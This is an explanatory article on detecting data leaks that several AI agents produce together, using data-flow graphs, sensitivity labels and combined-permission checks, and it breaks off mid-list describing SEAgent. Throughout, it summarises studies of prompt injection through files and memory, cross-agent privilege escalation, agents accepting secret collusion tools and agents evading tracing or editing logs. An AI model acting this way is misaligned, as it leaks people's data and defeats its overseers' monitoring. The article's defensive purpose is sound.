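# Detecting coordinated misbehaviour across several AI agents from data-flow graphs and combined permissions

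## What can a group of agents do that no single agent is allowed to do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that do things like query a database, edit a file or send an email. Many organisations now run several agents side by side, each with a narrow job and limited permissions. Coordinated misbehaviour is a harmful result that several agents' actions produce together, whether or not any agent intended it. Typically, one agent reads confidential records and another, which cannot open them, sends their contents to someone outside the organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) starts from the premise that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, so the analysis has to cover the whole system and how its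 agents interact.

Engineers can check for leaks across several agents in two ways. They can record agents and data transfers as a graph and search it for a path from a sensitive read to an external write. They can also combine the permissions of all the agents that can affect one another and check whether the combined set exceeds what one agent should hold.

### Four agents in one company

For example, a company might run four agents, each with two permissions. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource.

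| Agent | May read | May write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Records | the customer database | the shared file |
| Report | the shared file | messages to the Outreach agent |
| Outreach | messages from the Report agent | email to outside addresses |
| Calendar | the shared file | invitations to outside addresses |

The customer database is a source, meaning a resource or operation from which sensitive data enters the system. The outbound emails and invitations are sinks, meaning operations that can send data out of the system or have some other consequential effect.

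Company policy forbids any agent that can read the customer database to send anything outside. An auditor goes down the table. The Records agent can read the database but has no way out. Outreach and Calendar have a way out but cannot open the database, and Report can do neither, so all four pass. Then the Records agent copies forty customers' names and phone numbers into the shared file for a quarterly summary. The Report agent reads the file and puts the names into a message, and the Outreach agent pastes the message into an email to a supplier. The data has left the company, and no agent has exceeded its permissions. (The Calendar agent offers a shorter route, since it can read the same file and paste it into an invitation.)

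In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that leaked data. One agent could only query a database of job applicants, another could only send emails and Slack messages, and a third directed the two. Each ran CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans its actions. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Despite these defences, an instruction hidden in the database caused the system to email the applicants' data to an outside address as well.

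CaMeL can also enforce rules about who may receive private data, but the researchers had left those rules empty, so the failure was in its protection of the agents' plans. Defending each agent separately still stopped nearly all attacks on their wider benchmark, where the success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate defences, and 0.0% with a version that tracks where data came from as it passes between agents.

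*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that better vetting of individual agents would close the gap. Its short proof can be applied to the four agents. Suppose there is a list of approved agents such that a pair of agents is safe exactly when both are on the list. Records must be on it, because Records and an agent that only files documents internally make a safe pair. Outreach must be on it too, because Outreach and an agent that reads only the public price catalogue make a safe pair. Records and Outreach would then both be on the list, but they leak once data can pass between them, so no such list can exist. The company could still write a cruder list, such as one that bans every agent with outbound email, which would prevent this leak but also forbid a lot of harmless work.

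### Three causes, one trace

Suppose an investigator has only the log, in which Records read the database and wrote the file, Report read the file and sent a message, and Outreach sent an email. At least three explanations fit this log.

The agents may have been pursuing an aim that their owner forbids, and language models do sometimes go along with such aims. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether competing agents would use secret tools for colluding after the researchers had told them plainly that the tools were unfair to the others. Acceptance was widespread, and models often acknowledged the unfairness as they accepted, though refusals depended on how the researchers framed the offer. *PROVE* (2026) recounts how agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without any human directing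 them.

An outsider may also mislead one agent, which then uses the others. One way to do this is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. It works because language models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem. The misled agent doesn't need any dangerous permission itself if an agent connected to it has one. In a case that Willison relays from the security firm PromptArmor, a poisoned web page led the agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool to gather a user's credentials and send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that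 misuses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. Six national cyber security agencies warn about it in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and they add that the resulting logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

In the third story, nobody intends harm. Somebody asked for a quarterly summary, the Records agent copied more columns than the summary needed, and nobody downstream removed them. Agents seem prone to this. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tests whether agents disclose more than a task requires. Support tickets scored worst on all three reported leakage measures, and handoffs, comments and notes leaked substantially more than the original backend records. When agents write a ticket or a handoff, they tend to write a full description using whatever they have seen so far. The Gradient Institute's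 full report for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), partly attributes this to training, because most models learned to talk to one user at a time and never learned to track who is allowed to know what. It cites leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt.

A detector does not have to decide between these stories, because in all of them customer data travels from the database to an outside address. A log can record that movement, but not a model's intent. Several designers of defences take this approach explicitly. The tool gateway in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats every agent as untrusted, and its guarantees hold whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task. *Tracking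 Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) groups misaligned, injected and malicious models together and guards against the flow of classified data to an unauthorised destination. Even *Colosseum* (2026), which studies collusion itself, models it as a measurable departure from the group's intended objective.

Requiring a detector to settle blame before raising an alarm would also be impractical, because the detector would get stuck on the hardest part of the investigation. The six agencies observe that when several agents each make a small decision within a limited scope, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the outcome. Intent matters after the alarm, because a careless prompt and a planted instruction need different fixes.

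Looking only at the result doesn't separate legitimate data flows from misuse, though. An email that sends a customer her own invoice also carries data from the customer database to an outside address, so somebody has to specify in advance which flows are legitimate.

### Two rules written for single agents

The best-known advice on preventing such leaks predates most of this work and concerns one agent at a time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can exploit an agent that has all three by planting an instruction in the untrusted content. Willison tells users to avoid the combination because nobody knows how to reliably stop models from following such instructions.

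Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same thought into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should run only under supervision, such as by a human who approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders (giving up A), work without access to sensitive data (giving up B), or email new recipients only after a human has checked the draft (giving up C).

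Suppose we apply the rules to the four agents, and the customer database has a complaints field where customers can type anything. The Records agent has private data and untrusted content but cannot communicate externally. The Report agent reads one internal file and sends internal messages. The Outreach agent can communicate externally, but it has no access to private data, and its only input is messages from another of the company's own agents. So none of these three has the full trifecta. The Calendar agent is the doubtful case. It passes as long as the reviewer treats the shared file as ordinary, but fails once the Records agent copies names and complaints into that file.

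Meta's wording makes the split even easier, because Meta counts properties per session and treats a fresh context window (the text a model has in view) as a new session. Each agent with its own context window therefore starts from zero. A strict reviewer could object that writing the shared file changes state, which property C includes, so the Records agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A reviewer who reserves C for effects on outsiders and important systems would let it run unsupervised.

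The danger remains either way, because untrusted text, private data and an outbound channel are still connected, now through a file and a message.

It would be unfair to blame the rules' inventors for this, because both rules can be read as covering a group of agents. Willison elsewhere words the trifecta for any "LLM-based system", which the four agents together are. Meta tells designers to concentrate on breaking the chain from A to B to C, and that chain can run through several agents. But both rules are about prompt injection. If every input is trustworthy, the Rule of Two lets a single agent read private data and send it out, and Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. The careless quarterly summary therefore falls outside the Rule of Two even when one agent does all the work.

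Splitting work among agents can provide protection when very little information can pass between them. *L3M* (2026), which presents a system for running agents under strict permissions, describes an agent that must act on bug reports anyone can write. A fresh subagent with no permissions reads the report and answers one question, and the surrounding program turns the answer into "yes", "no" or "unclear". The main agent never reads the report, so a malicious report can at worst change which word comes back. This limits its influence to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per question, provided that timing and failures carry no other information.

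The Report agent's message to the Outreach agent is free text with no such limit, and the company may have no ready way to add one. According to *AgentLeak* (2026), current frameworks for building agents check what enters and leaves the system but offer no way to monitor or restrict the messages inside it. The six agencies advise using separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on the handoffs. A company that separates the functions without controlling the handoffs gets the four agents in the table.

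Agents' permissions may not stay as the company set them. In September 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one coding agent could expand another's permissions by changing its settings on the same computer. Willison (2025) notes in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that the better coding agents could no longer edit their own settings by then, but running two of them side by side brought the vulnerability back.

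### What the path check and the permission check need to know

Some vendors already recommend reviewing agents' capabilities in combination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to review each capability both alone and together with the others, because access to sensitive data plus the ability to send data externally creates a path for disclosure. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse aggregate permissions, because several roles that each look reasonable can together allow a high-impact chain of actions. Both recommendations mainly concern one agent with many tools or roles, but the reasoning also applies to many agents with one tool each.

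The path check looks for data flows that actually happened. It needs a list of the sources and sinks and a record of who read, wrote and sent what, in which order. From the record it builds a data-flow graph, a directed graph whose nodes are agents and resources and whose edges are transfers of data. It then searches for a route from a source to a sink, often using a sensitivity label that travels with the data. Here it would find the route from the customer database through the Records agent, the shared file, the Report agent and the Outreach agent to an outside address. If the Calendar agent had also sent an invitation after reading the file, the check would find that route too. If nobody recorded the message from Report to Outreach, the graph would lack that edge and the check would miss the route through the Outreach agent.

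The permission check looks at what the agents could do. It needs every agent's permissions, a list of forbidden combinations (sets of permissions that policy says one agent, or one group able to cooperate, must not hold together), and knowledge of which agents can affect which others. It needs no traffic, so the company can run it before switching anything on. Records can affect Report through the file, and Report can affect Outreach through messages. Together the three can read the customer database and send email outside the company, and the policy forbids any one agent to do both. They would fail the check on the day they were installed, even if Records never wrote a customer's name into the file.

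Both checks need somebody who can see all the agents. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, a monitor that read every agent's context would reduce the problem of many agents to that of one. In practice, though, agents may belong to different parties with different safeguards. The four agents here have one owner, who can inspect them all. But if the supplier who receives the email has an agent reading the inbox, the owner cannot inspect that agent.

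## How is agents' activity turned into a data-flow graph?

Turning a log into a data-flow graph is mostly routine, but a few choices determine which leaks the path check can find.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, define such a graph as G = (V, E, A). V is the set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges between them. A holds attributes, which are facts attached to a node or an edge, such as a note that a message contains phone numbers. Each edge records one event as

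e = (l, s, r, o, t)

where s is the subject that acted, r is the relation (what the subject did), o is the object it acted on and t is the time. The letter l stands for the layer that produced the record, for instance an agent's own log or the operating system's.

A node can be anything that holds data or passes it on: an agent, a user, a tool, a file, a database, a network address or a process (a running program). Edges come from messages, delegated tasks, tool results, writes and reads. In Cai and colleagues' version, agents connect only to other agents and to processes, and the processes do the reading, writing and sending. This matches what happens inside a computer, where a program has to carry out each tool call. The four-agent example omits processes to make it easier to follow, so each agent reads and writes directly.

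A data-flow edge points in the direction the data moves, which is not always from the subject of an event to its object. When the Records agent reads the customer database, Records is the subject, but the edge points from the database to Records. For writes and messages, the edge points from subject to object. A tool call needs an edge in each direction because the agent sends arguments and gets a result back. The arguments can leak data too. For example, an agent that searches the web for a customer's phone number gives that number to the search company.

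Here is a log of seven minutes at the company, with the edge that each event produces. The shared file has the name "notes".

| Time | Event | Data-flow edge |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Records reads the customer database | customer database → Records |
| 09:01 | Records writes notes | Records → notes |
| 09:02 | Calendar sends an external invitation | Calendar → outside |
| 09:03 | Report reads notes | notes → Report |
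| 09:04 | Calendar reads notes | notes → Calendar |
| 09:05 | Report messages Outreach | Report → Outreach |
| 09:06 | Outreach sends an external email | Outreach → outside |

The graph has seven nodes: the four agents, the customer database, the notes file, and one node for all outside addresses. An auditor who wants to know which supplier received which data would give each address its own node. Each edge has a timestamp, because data can travel along a route only if the steps happen in order.

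### Why the shared file needs its own node

The only message between agents in this log goes from Report to Outreach. If the graph had only agents as nodes and only messages as edges, it would contain that one edge and leave Records unconnected. It would miss the step from Records to Report, because Report reads what Records writes without the two exchanging a message. Some defences do work on message graphs. Cai and colleagues mention one, G-Safeguard, which prunes suspicious edges from the graph.

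Giving each file its own node takes fewer edges than connecting every writer directly to every later reader. With five writers and eight readers, a file node needs thirteen edges, while direct connections can need up to forty. A file node can also represent data that an agent has written but no agent has read yet, which direct connections can't.

That waiting period can be long. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two separate sessions of a coding agent, connected only by AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents load for guidance. In the first session, the agent wrote an instruction into the file telling any later reader to answer an ordinary request by running a certain command. In the later session, the agent loaded the file, received an ordinary request and silently ran the command.

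Where possible, a graph should identify each file by the internal number the operating system gives it, because that number stays the same when the file is renamed. If the graph uses names instead and somebody renames notes between 09:01 and 09:03, the file will appear as two unrelated files and the chain will break. Copying is less of a problem, because the program that makes the copy reads one file and writes another, and the log records both events.

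### Where the records come from

Events are easiest to collect in the agent framework, the software library developers use to build agents. Products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record prompts, model responses and the tool calls that the framework declares. These traces usually name the agent and include the text that led up to each action, but they omit anything that happens outside the framework. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can bypass this tracing with a single shell command. If the Outreach agent runs a script, the trace may contain only "run script: succeeded", even if the script opened the notes file and contacted a server.

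A company can also collect events at a tool gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through, like the one in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. A gateway can record the full arguments and results of each call, and a bug in an agent's code won't switch the recording off. But the gateway records only the calls that go through it. If Records and Report run on the same computer and can both open files directly, they can exchange notes that the gateway doesn't record. The gateway also doesn't record what a tool does internally after accepting a call.

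The operating system sits underneath both. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can log each request. This log is hard to avoid on any one machine, but it contains very little information about what the data means. At 09:06 it would show a process sending encrypted bytes to a mail provider, which would look much the same whether they contained a newsletter or forty customers' phone numbers. If the notes file moved to a cloud drive, the log would show even less, because the kernel would record connections to the drive's servers but not which file an agent opened. Bao and colleagues add that kernel records attach events to processes, so a whole agent session becomes a single node however many requests the agent handled.

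Each machine also keeps its own log. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in a system of 45 agents spread over five machines. An analyst who reads only the third machine's log finds one failed attempt by an agent to escape confinement. The scouting happened on the first machine and the successful escape on the fourth, so nothing in the third machine's log looks like a joint operation. Somebody has to combine the logs before building the graph.

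They should also keep the logs where the agents can't edit them, because an agent that can delete log entries can remove edges from the graph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found little reporting of logs that would reveal tampering.

### Matching the layers

A framework trace explains an action, and a kernel record confirms its effect. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an investigator needs both to trace an alert to its cause.

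Deciding which records belong together is difficult. The framework might log that Outreach called its email tool, while the kernel logs that process 4127 sent two kilobytes to an IP address. Cai and colleagues align these records by time and translate their different identifiers into common ones. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built, checks whether the process descends from the agent's own process, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the event.

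In one test, a software project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the chain from the web page to the outgoing connection. A second language model then classified the merged trace as an attack. Monitoring slowed the agent's work by 2.9% on average across three ordinary coding tasks.

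These clues work best when effects follow quickly. Bao and colleagues give an example of a delayed effect, in which an attacker gets an agent to install a scheduled job. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection to the attacker. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside a half-second window.

Their own tool, AgentLoupe, avoids guessing by attaching a number to each new prompt. The number passes from a parent process to its children, from a process to any file it writes, and from a file to any process that opens it. When the scheduler opened the malicious script, it picked up the number of the conversation that had produced the script. AgentLoupe slowed three test tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%. This case and the AGENTS.md one are the only evidence that it links events correctly, and Bao and colleagues say they have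 not yet measured how often the numbers spread too far or get lost.

### Shared accounts

Matching gets harder when agents share an account. Suppose all four agents use one login for the database, the file store and the mail server. The logs of those systems then record a single actor, so a graph built from them has one node instead of four, and an investigator can't tell which agent sent the email. The graph also shows leaks that never happened, because Calendar's invitation at 09:02 seems to come from the same actor that read the customer database at 09:00.

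Framework traces can often restore the agents' names. But if two agents open the same file within the same half-second, under the same account and in the same process, none of AgentSight's clues will distinguish them. It is simpler to give every agent its own account from the start.

Giving each agent a separate identity still doesn't settle who was responsible. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran tasks in which several agents worked together and one misused its ordinary role, for example by claiming an approval it had no right to give. They then tried to identify that agent from the records. Using only the logs of the communication protocols, they scored 29.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Adding evidence that connected what each agent received with what it did next raised the score to 95.5%. This is a strong argument for recording reads and actions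 as well as messages. However, the study excluded collusion, so every case had one culprit, and we can learn little from it about how well anyone could divide responsibility among several agents.

### BackTracker and the provenance graph

Investigators of computer break-ins were drawing similar graphs, called provenance graphs, long before language-model agents existed. *Minos* (2026), which uses language models to search these graphs, describes them as built from kernel audit records, with processes and files as nodes and causal dependencies as edges.

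An early example is BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen built at the University of Michigan in 2003. An administrator starts from something suspicious, such as a modified system file. BackTracker reads the event log backwards and keeps a set of objects that could have contributed. Each object has a time limit. If an event affected an object in the set before that object's limit, BackTracker adds whatever caused the event to the set and gives it its own limit. It ignores all other events.

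In the company's log, the procedure could start from Outreach at 09:06, when it sent the email, and work backwards. Report joins the set because it messaged Outreach at 09:05. The procedure skips Calendar's read at 09:04 because it affected nothing in the set. The notes file joins with a limit of 09:03, when Report read it. The invitation at 09:02 is irrelevant. Records joins because it wrote to the notes file at 09:01, before the limit, and the customer database follows. If Records had written to the file at 09:04 instead, the procedure would have left it out, because Report had already read the file.

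On real machines, this backward search removes most of the log but can still leave thousands of events. King and Chen set up a computer as bait for attackers, and its log for one day held 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from one altered program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. Filtering rules then cut this to 24 objects and 28 events, few enough for a person to read.

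Some of the filtering removed files that connected nearly everything. One was the command history, which each command shell read when it started and wrote when it closed, so every session depended on all the earlier ones. Removing the file made the graph readable but risked hiding a real step in an attack. A memory file that every agent reads at the start of a task and updates at the end would clutter an agent graph in the same way, but ignoring it would be riskier because planted instructions can travel through such a file.

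### Dependency explosion

More generally, the clutter arises because a long-running program takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and a log of its reads and writes doesn't show which input led to which output. To be safe, the investigator has to assume that every output might depend on everything that came before it. Lee, Zhang and Xu call this "dependence explosion" in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*; other researchers call it "dependency explosion".

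In one example, a user clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program through the Firefox browser. The user had visited only 11 websites in 29 minutes, but the resulting graph linked Firefox to 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered the file. Timing didn't help identify the source either, because the connection closest to when Firefox saved the file was to Google.

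Lee and colleagues address this problem by splitting a long-running program into units. Such programs mostly work in a loop that handles one event after another, and all 94 applications they examined had this structure. Each pass through the loop becomes its own node, with extra edges where one pass hands work to another. In the Firefox case, this cut the number of edges from 354 to 23. Across three case studies, the graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from ordinary system-call logs.

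An agent with a long context has the same problem. Suppose the Report agent works all day in one context, reading 40 files in the morning and sending 60 messages in the afternoon. The log gives the Report node 100 edges, which form 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible routes from a file to a message, although each message may depend on only one or two files. If one of the files held customer data, the graph shows all 60 messages as possible leaks.

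Splitting an agent's work into units is harder to justify than splitting Firefox's. Browser tabs are mostly separate, since a page in one rarely affects a download in another. A language model uses everything in its context whenever it writes, so a name from the morning's files can turn up in an afternoon message about something else. As a compromise, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number and keeps a link to the old one in the log, so an investigator can look at one task on its own and still trace it back. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of dependency explosion remains. If practical, a company could start each task with an empty context, which would separate the tasks except for whatever the agent reads back from memory or files.

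Another response is to state how certain each link is. *GRADE* (2026) keeps two sets of edges over the same steps. The first shows what the agent did and comes directly from the log. The second shows what each step relied on, which logs don't record, so each of its edges is graded by the kind of evidence behind it. "Relied on" can mean different things, however. Wang and colleagues separate evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it, since a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. Support is the wrong test for finding leaks, because a phone number pasted into an outgoing email has left the company whether or not it supported anything the email said.

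### Agent-BOM: joining configuration to execution

The graphs described so far record what agents did but not what they were set up to do, which an investigator often needs to know to judge an event. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one graph called Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

In one approach, the graph is B = (A, V, E, α), where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the edges, and α a function that attaches security attributes to nodes and edges, such as where a piece of text came from or whether a user confirmed an action. The nodes form two layers: a static layer of things that exist before a task begins, including models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and a runtime layer of things that arise during the task, including outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions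 and actions. Edges connect nodes within a layer, across layers (as when an action invokes a tool), or between agents (for messages, delegated tasks or shared memory).

In the company's graph, the static layer would connect Calendar to its invitation tool even if Calendar never used it, and the runtime layer would include the read at 09:04. The static layer, which is drawn from configuration, is enough for the permission check, but an investigator asking why an email was sent needs both layers.

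An audit rule in Agent-BOM says where to start, which edges to follow backwards towards a cause, which to follow forwards towards an effect, and what conditions the resulting path must meet. Li and colleagues built this as a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent framework, with GPT-5 as the model, and reproduced four attacks:

- A command to delete the agent's workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule, went into long-term memory in one session and ran in a later one.
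- An add-on that claimed to report the weather read sensitive local files and sent them to an outside server.
- In a team of three agents, somebody altered the goal on its way to one agent, which then passed the altered task to another.
- A malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent stored this as a user preference and later acted on it when a user simply asked for an email.

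In each case, the audit recovered a path from the attack's origin to its effect. In the email case, the path ran from the malicious agent's prompt through a message and a stored memory to the unconfirmed email. A list of tool calls alone would have shown only that an agent with email access sent an email after a user asked it to.

The researchers staged these four attacks themselves, so the results show that the graph can represent such a chain but don't give a false-positive rate. Following the graph's edges also can't settle everything the rules check, such as whether a goal has drifted from the user's original request. The method depends on detailed records. The plugin captured how OpenClaw assembled each prompt and how model outputs affected later steps, and Li and colleagues warn that a framework with only coarse logs will produce an incomplete graph. They count shared memory and work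 passed between several agents among the hardest cases, because the paths get longer and it becomes harder to tell which agent started them.

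## How does a system flag a sensitive read that leads to an external write?

Once the graph exists, somebody could search it for every route from a source to a sink. It is cheaper to put a label on each node and update the labels as events come in. A label is a mark that records how sensitive, or how trusted, a node's contents are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each source, for instance "customer data" for the customer database, and list the labels that each sink may receive.
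2. Take the events in time order.
3. When data moves from one node to another, add the sender's labels to the receiver's. This applies to reads as well as writes.
4. When data reaches a sink, compare the sender's labels with the sink's list, and raise an alert if the sender has a label that isn't on it.

### Denning's lattice

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) worked out how labels should combine. It addressed much the same problem on computers that many people shared. A user without clearance might get at a secret file by collaborating "in arbitrarily ingenious ways" with users who could open it, and most access controls of the day checked only who opened a file directly.

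Denning's model sorts information into classes. A flow relation defines which classes information may move between, and an operator gives the class of anything made from two inputs. She showed that, under mild assumptions, this operator must be the least upper bound, the lowest class at least as restrictive as both inputs. A document that draws on a confidential file and a secret file is therefore secret. The classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

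Classes can also be sets. In another of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a document that combines medical and financial data may go only where both kinds may go. The least upper bound is the union of the two sets, which is what "add" means in step 3. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes systems for AI agents that instead label data with its permitted readers, which makes the least upper bound the intersection. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

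Denning showed that when labels form a lattice, a sequence of operations satisfies the flow relation if each operation does. A monitor therefore needs to store only the current labels, not the history that produced them.

Labels may be fixed or may change with a node's contents. In the company, the outside world has a fixed label that never admits customer data, while the labels of the agents and the notes file depend on what they have taken in. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

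```
label[x] = {} for every node x
label[customer database] = {customer data}

for each event in time order:
    a = the node that data leaves
    b = the node that data enters
    if b is outside the company:
        if label[a] has anything that b may not receive:
            flag the event
    else:
        label[b] = label[b] ∪ label[a]
```

The program needs only one pass through the log. With n events and k kinds of label, this takes on the order of nk steps, plus about n log n to sort the log if the events arrive out of order. *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs* (2018) notes that a breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from one node, can also find everything that node reaches in time order. However, a company with twenty sources would have to run that search twenty times. To show an investigator the route behind an alert, the program can store the event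 that first brought each label to each node and follow those events backwards.

### Running it on the log

This table gives the label of every node after each event in the seven-minute log. C means the node may hold customer data, and a dash means it has no label. The outside world's label is fixed, so its column shows the result of the test instead.

| Event | Database | Records | Notes | Report | Calendar | Outreach | Outside |
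|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 Records reads the database | C | C | – | – | – | – | |
| 09:01 Records writes notes | C | C | C | – | – | – | |
| 09:02 Calendar sends an invitation | C | C | C | – | – | – | pass |
| 09:03 Report reads notes | C | C | C | C | – | – | |
| 09:04 Calendar reads notes | C | C | C | C | C | – | |
| 09:05 Report messages Outreach | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| 09:06 Outreach sends an email | C | C | C | C | C | C | flag |

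The check flags the email at 09:06 because Outreach carries the label C by then. The label passed from the database through Records, notes and Report to Outreach. Researchers call this kind of route a time-respecting path because each transfer happens after the one before it.

The Calendar agent's invitation passes because Calendar had no label at 09:02. A graph without times would flag it, because the graph would contain an edge from notes to Calendar and another from Calendar to the outside, but would not show that the transfer to the outside came first. *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) gives a five-node example of the same error. The graph without times shows several routes from node 1 to node 5, but node 1 cannot reach node 5 by any of them, because it meets both possible go-betweens only after they have met node 5.

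However, Calendar has carried C since 09:04, so an invitation at 09:10 would raise an alert. *Temporal Networks* (2011) points out more generally that a claim about whether a time-respecting path exists is ambiguous unless it specifies a time window.

The system also needs a rule for events with the same timestamp. Suppose the log recorded only hours, so that Calendar's read and its invitation were both stamped 09:00. *Recognizing and Realizing Temporal Reachability Graphs* (2025) distinguishes strict paths, whose times must increase at every step, from non-strict paths, whose times may also stay the same. Only the non-strict rule would treat a leak through Calendar as possible. That rule seems better for security, since the strict one can hide a real leak, but it will produce more false alarms. It also complicates the single pass a little, because the program has to go over events with equal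 times repeatedly until no label changes.

As with dependency explosion, a label means only that customer data could have reached a node. The check would still have flagged Outreach's email if it had been about parking. But Outreach can't remove the label by paraphrasing the data, because the label is attached to the agent rather than to particular words.

### Lowering a label

By 09:05 all four agents carry the label C. After that, the check flags everything that Outreach and Calendar send, including an invitation to a job interview. Reads and messages can add labels but never remove them, so any group of agents that shares files will tend to end up with every agent carrying the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* likewise warns that the label on an agent's context quickly becomes too restrictive.

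Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested coding agents on 12 harmless tasks under a lock with a single yes-or-no mark. Once an agent had read anything untrusted or sensitive, the lock prevented it from writing files, running tests or using the network. The lock blocked the 10 tasks that began with outside input, such as a bug report or a crash log, and allowed the two that worked entirely offline.

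Finer labels help. Hegelich and colleagues' ActiveSecHarness gives each agent and file a label with two parts: trust (trusted, sanitized, derived or untrusted) and sensitivity (public or sensitive). When labels are combined, each part takes its own least upper bound. An agent that has worked from a summary of a public bug report counts as "derived" and "public", so it may edit files and run tests without a network connection. An agent marked "sensitive" may not use the network, however trusted its inputs are.

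With these labels, the system allowed all 12 harmless tasks and blocked all 12 attacks in the same test. Because there were only 12 harmless tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate reaches 26%. The result also relies on relabelling a bug report from "untrusted" to "derived" once an agent has summarised it, which is a little worrying because a summary can repeat an instruction hidden in the original.

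Some labels can safely go when the data goes. An agent that starts a task with an empty context can start with an empty label too, and so could a file after somebody has replaced everything in it. (ActiveSecHarness adds the new label to the old one at every write, so a file that once held secrets stays sensitive even after an overwrite.)

In other cases someone with the proper authority has to declassify the data, which means lowering its label, usually after redaction. The company could install a simple program that reads notes, removes names and phone numbers, and writes the remaining totals to a new file. Its security officer would decide in advance that the new file doesn't need label C. If Report then read only that file in a fresh context, its message would leave Outreach unlabelled and the email to the supplier would pass. The context has to be fresh because a Report agent that had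 already opened notes would still carry C.

The agent that wants to send the data shouldn't be able to lower its label, because a planted instruction could make it do so. In ActiveSecHarness, only a fixed redaction program or an explicit waiver from a human operator can change "sensitive" to "public". *SafeFlow* (2026) leaves the label in place and releases one held action at a time, if the task requires it and the recipient is authorised. It doesn't allow a model's written explanation to clear a label.

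Both kinds of authority can fail. Redaction programs look for patterns, and they can miss a secret that is written in an unexpected way. In their first test run, Hegelich and colleagues found that their rules missed a cloud access key written without quotation marks. A program with that gap could mark a file as public while it still contained a working key. People make mistakes too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by academic and industry researchers, warns that users approve prompts they don't understand and that administrators write overly permissive policies.

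### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, which checks paths in a graph while the agents are running and can stop a tool call before it happens. The graph's nodes are users, agents, tools, and databases in which agents look up background documents. Every tool call gets a new node, so two emails from the same agent stay separate.

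SEAgent doesn't pass labels along. It gives tools, agents and databases fixed attributes and looks for forbidden routes between them. A tool has five attributes:

- whether it acts on the local system, an external service or a physical device;
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- whether its sensitivity is low, moderate or high;
- whether its output may contain personal data;
- whether somebody has vetted its output.

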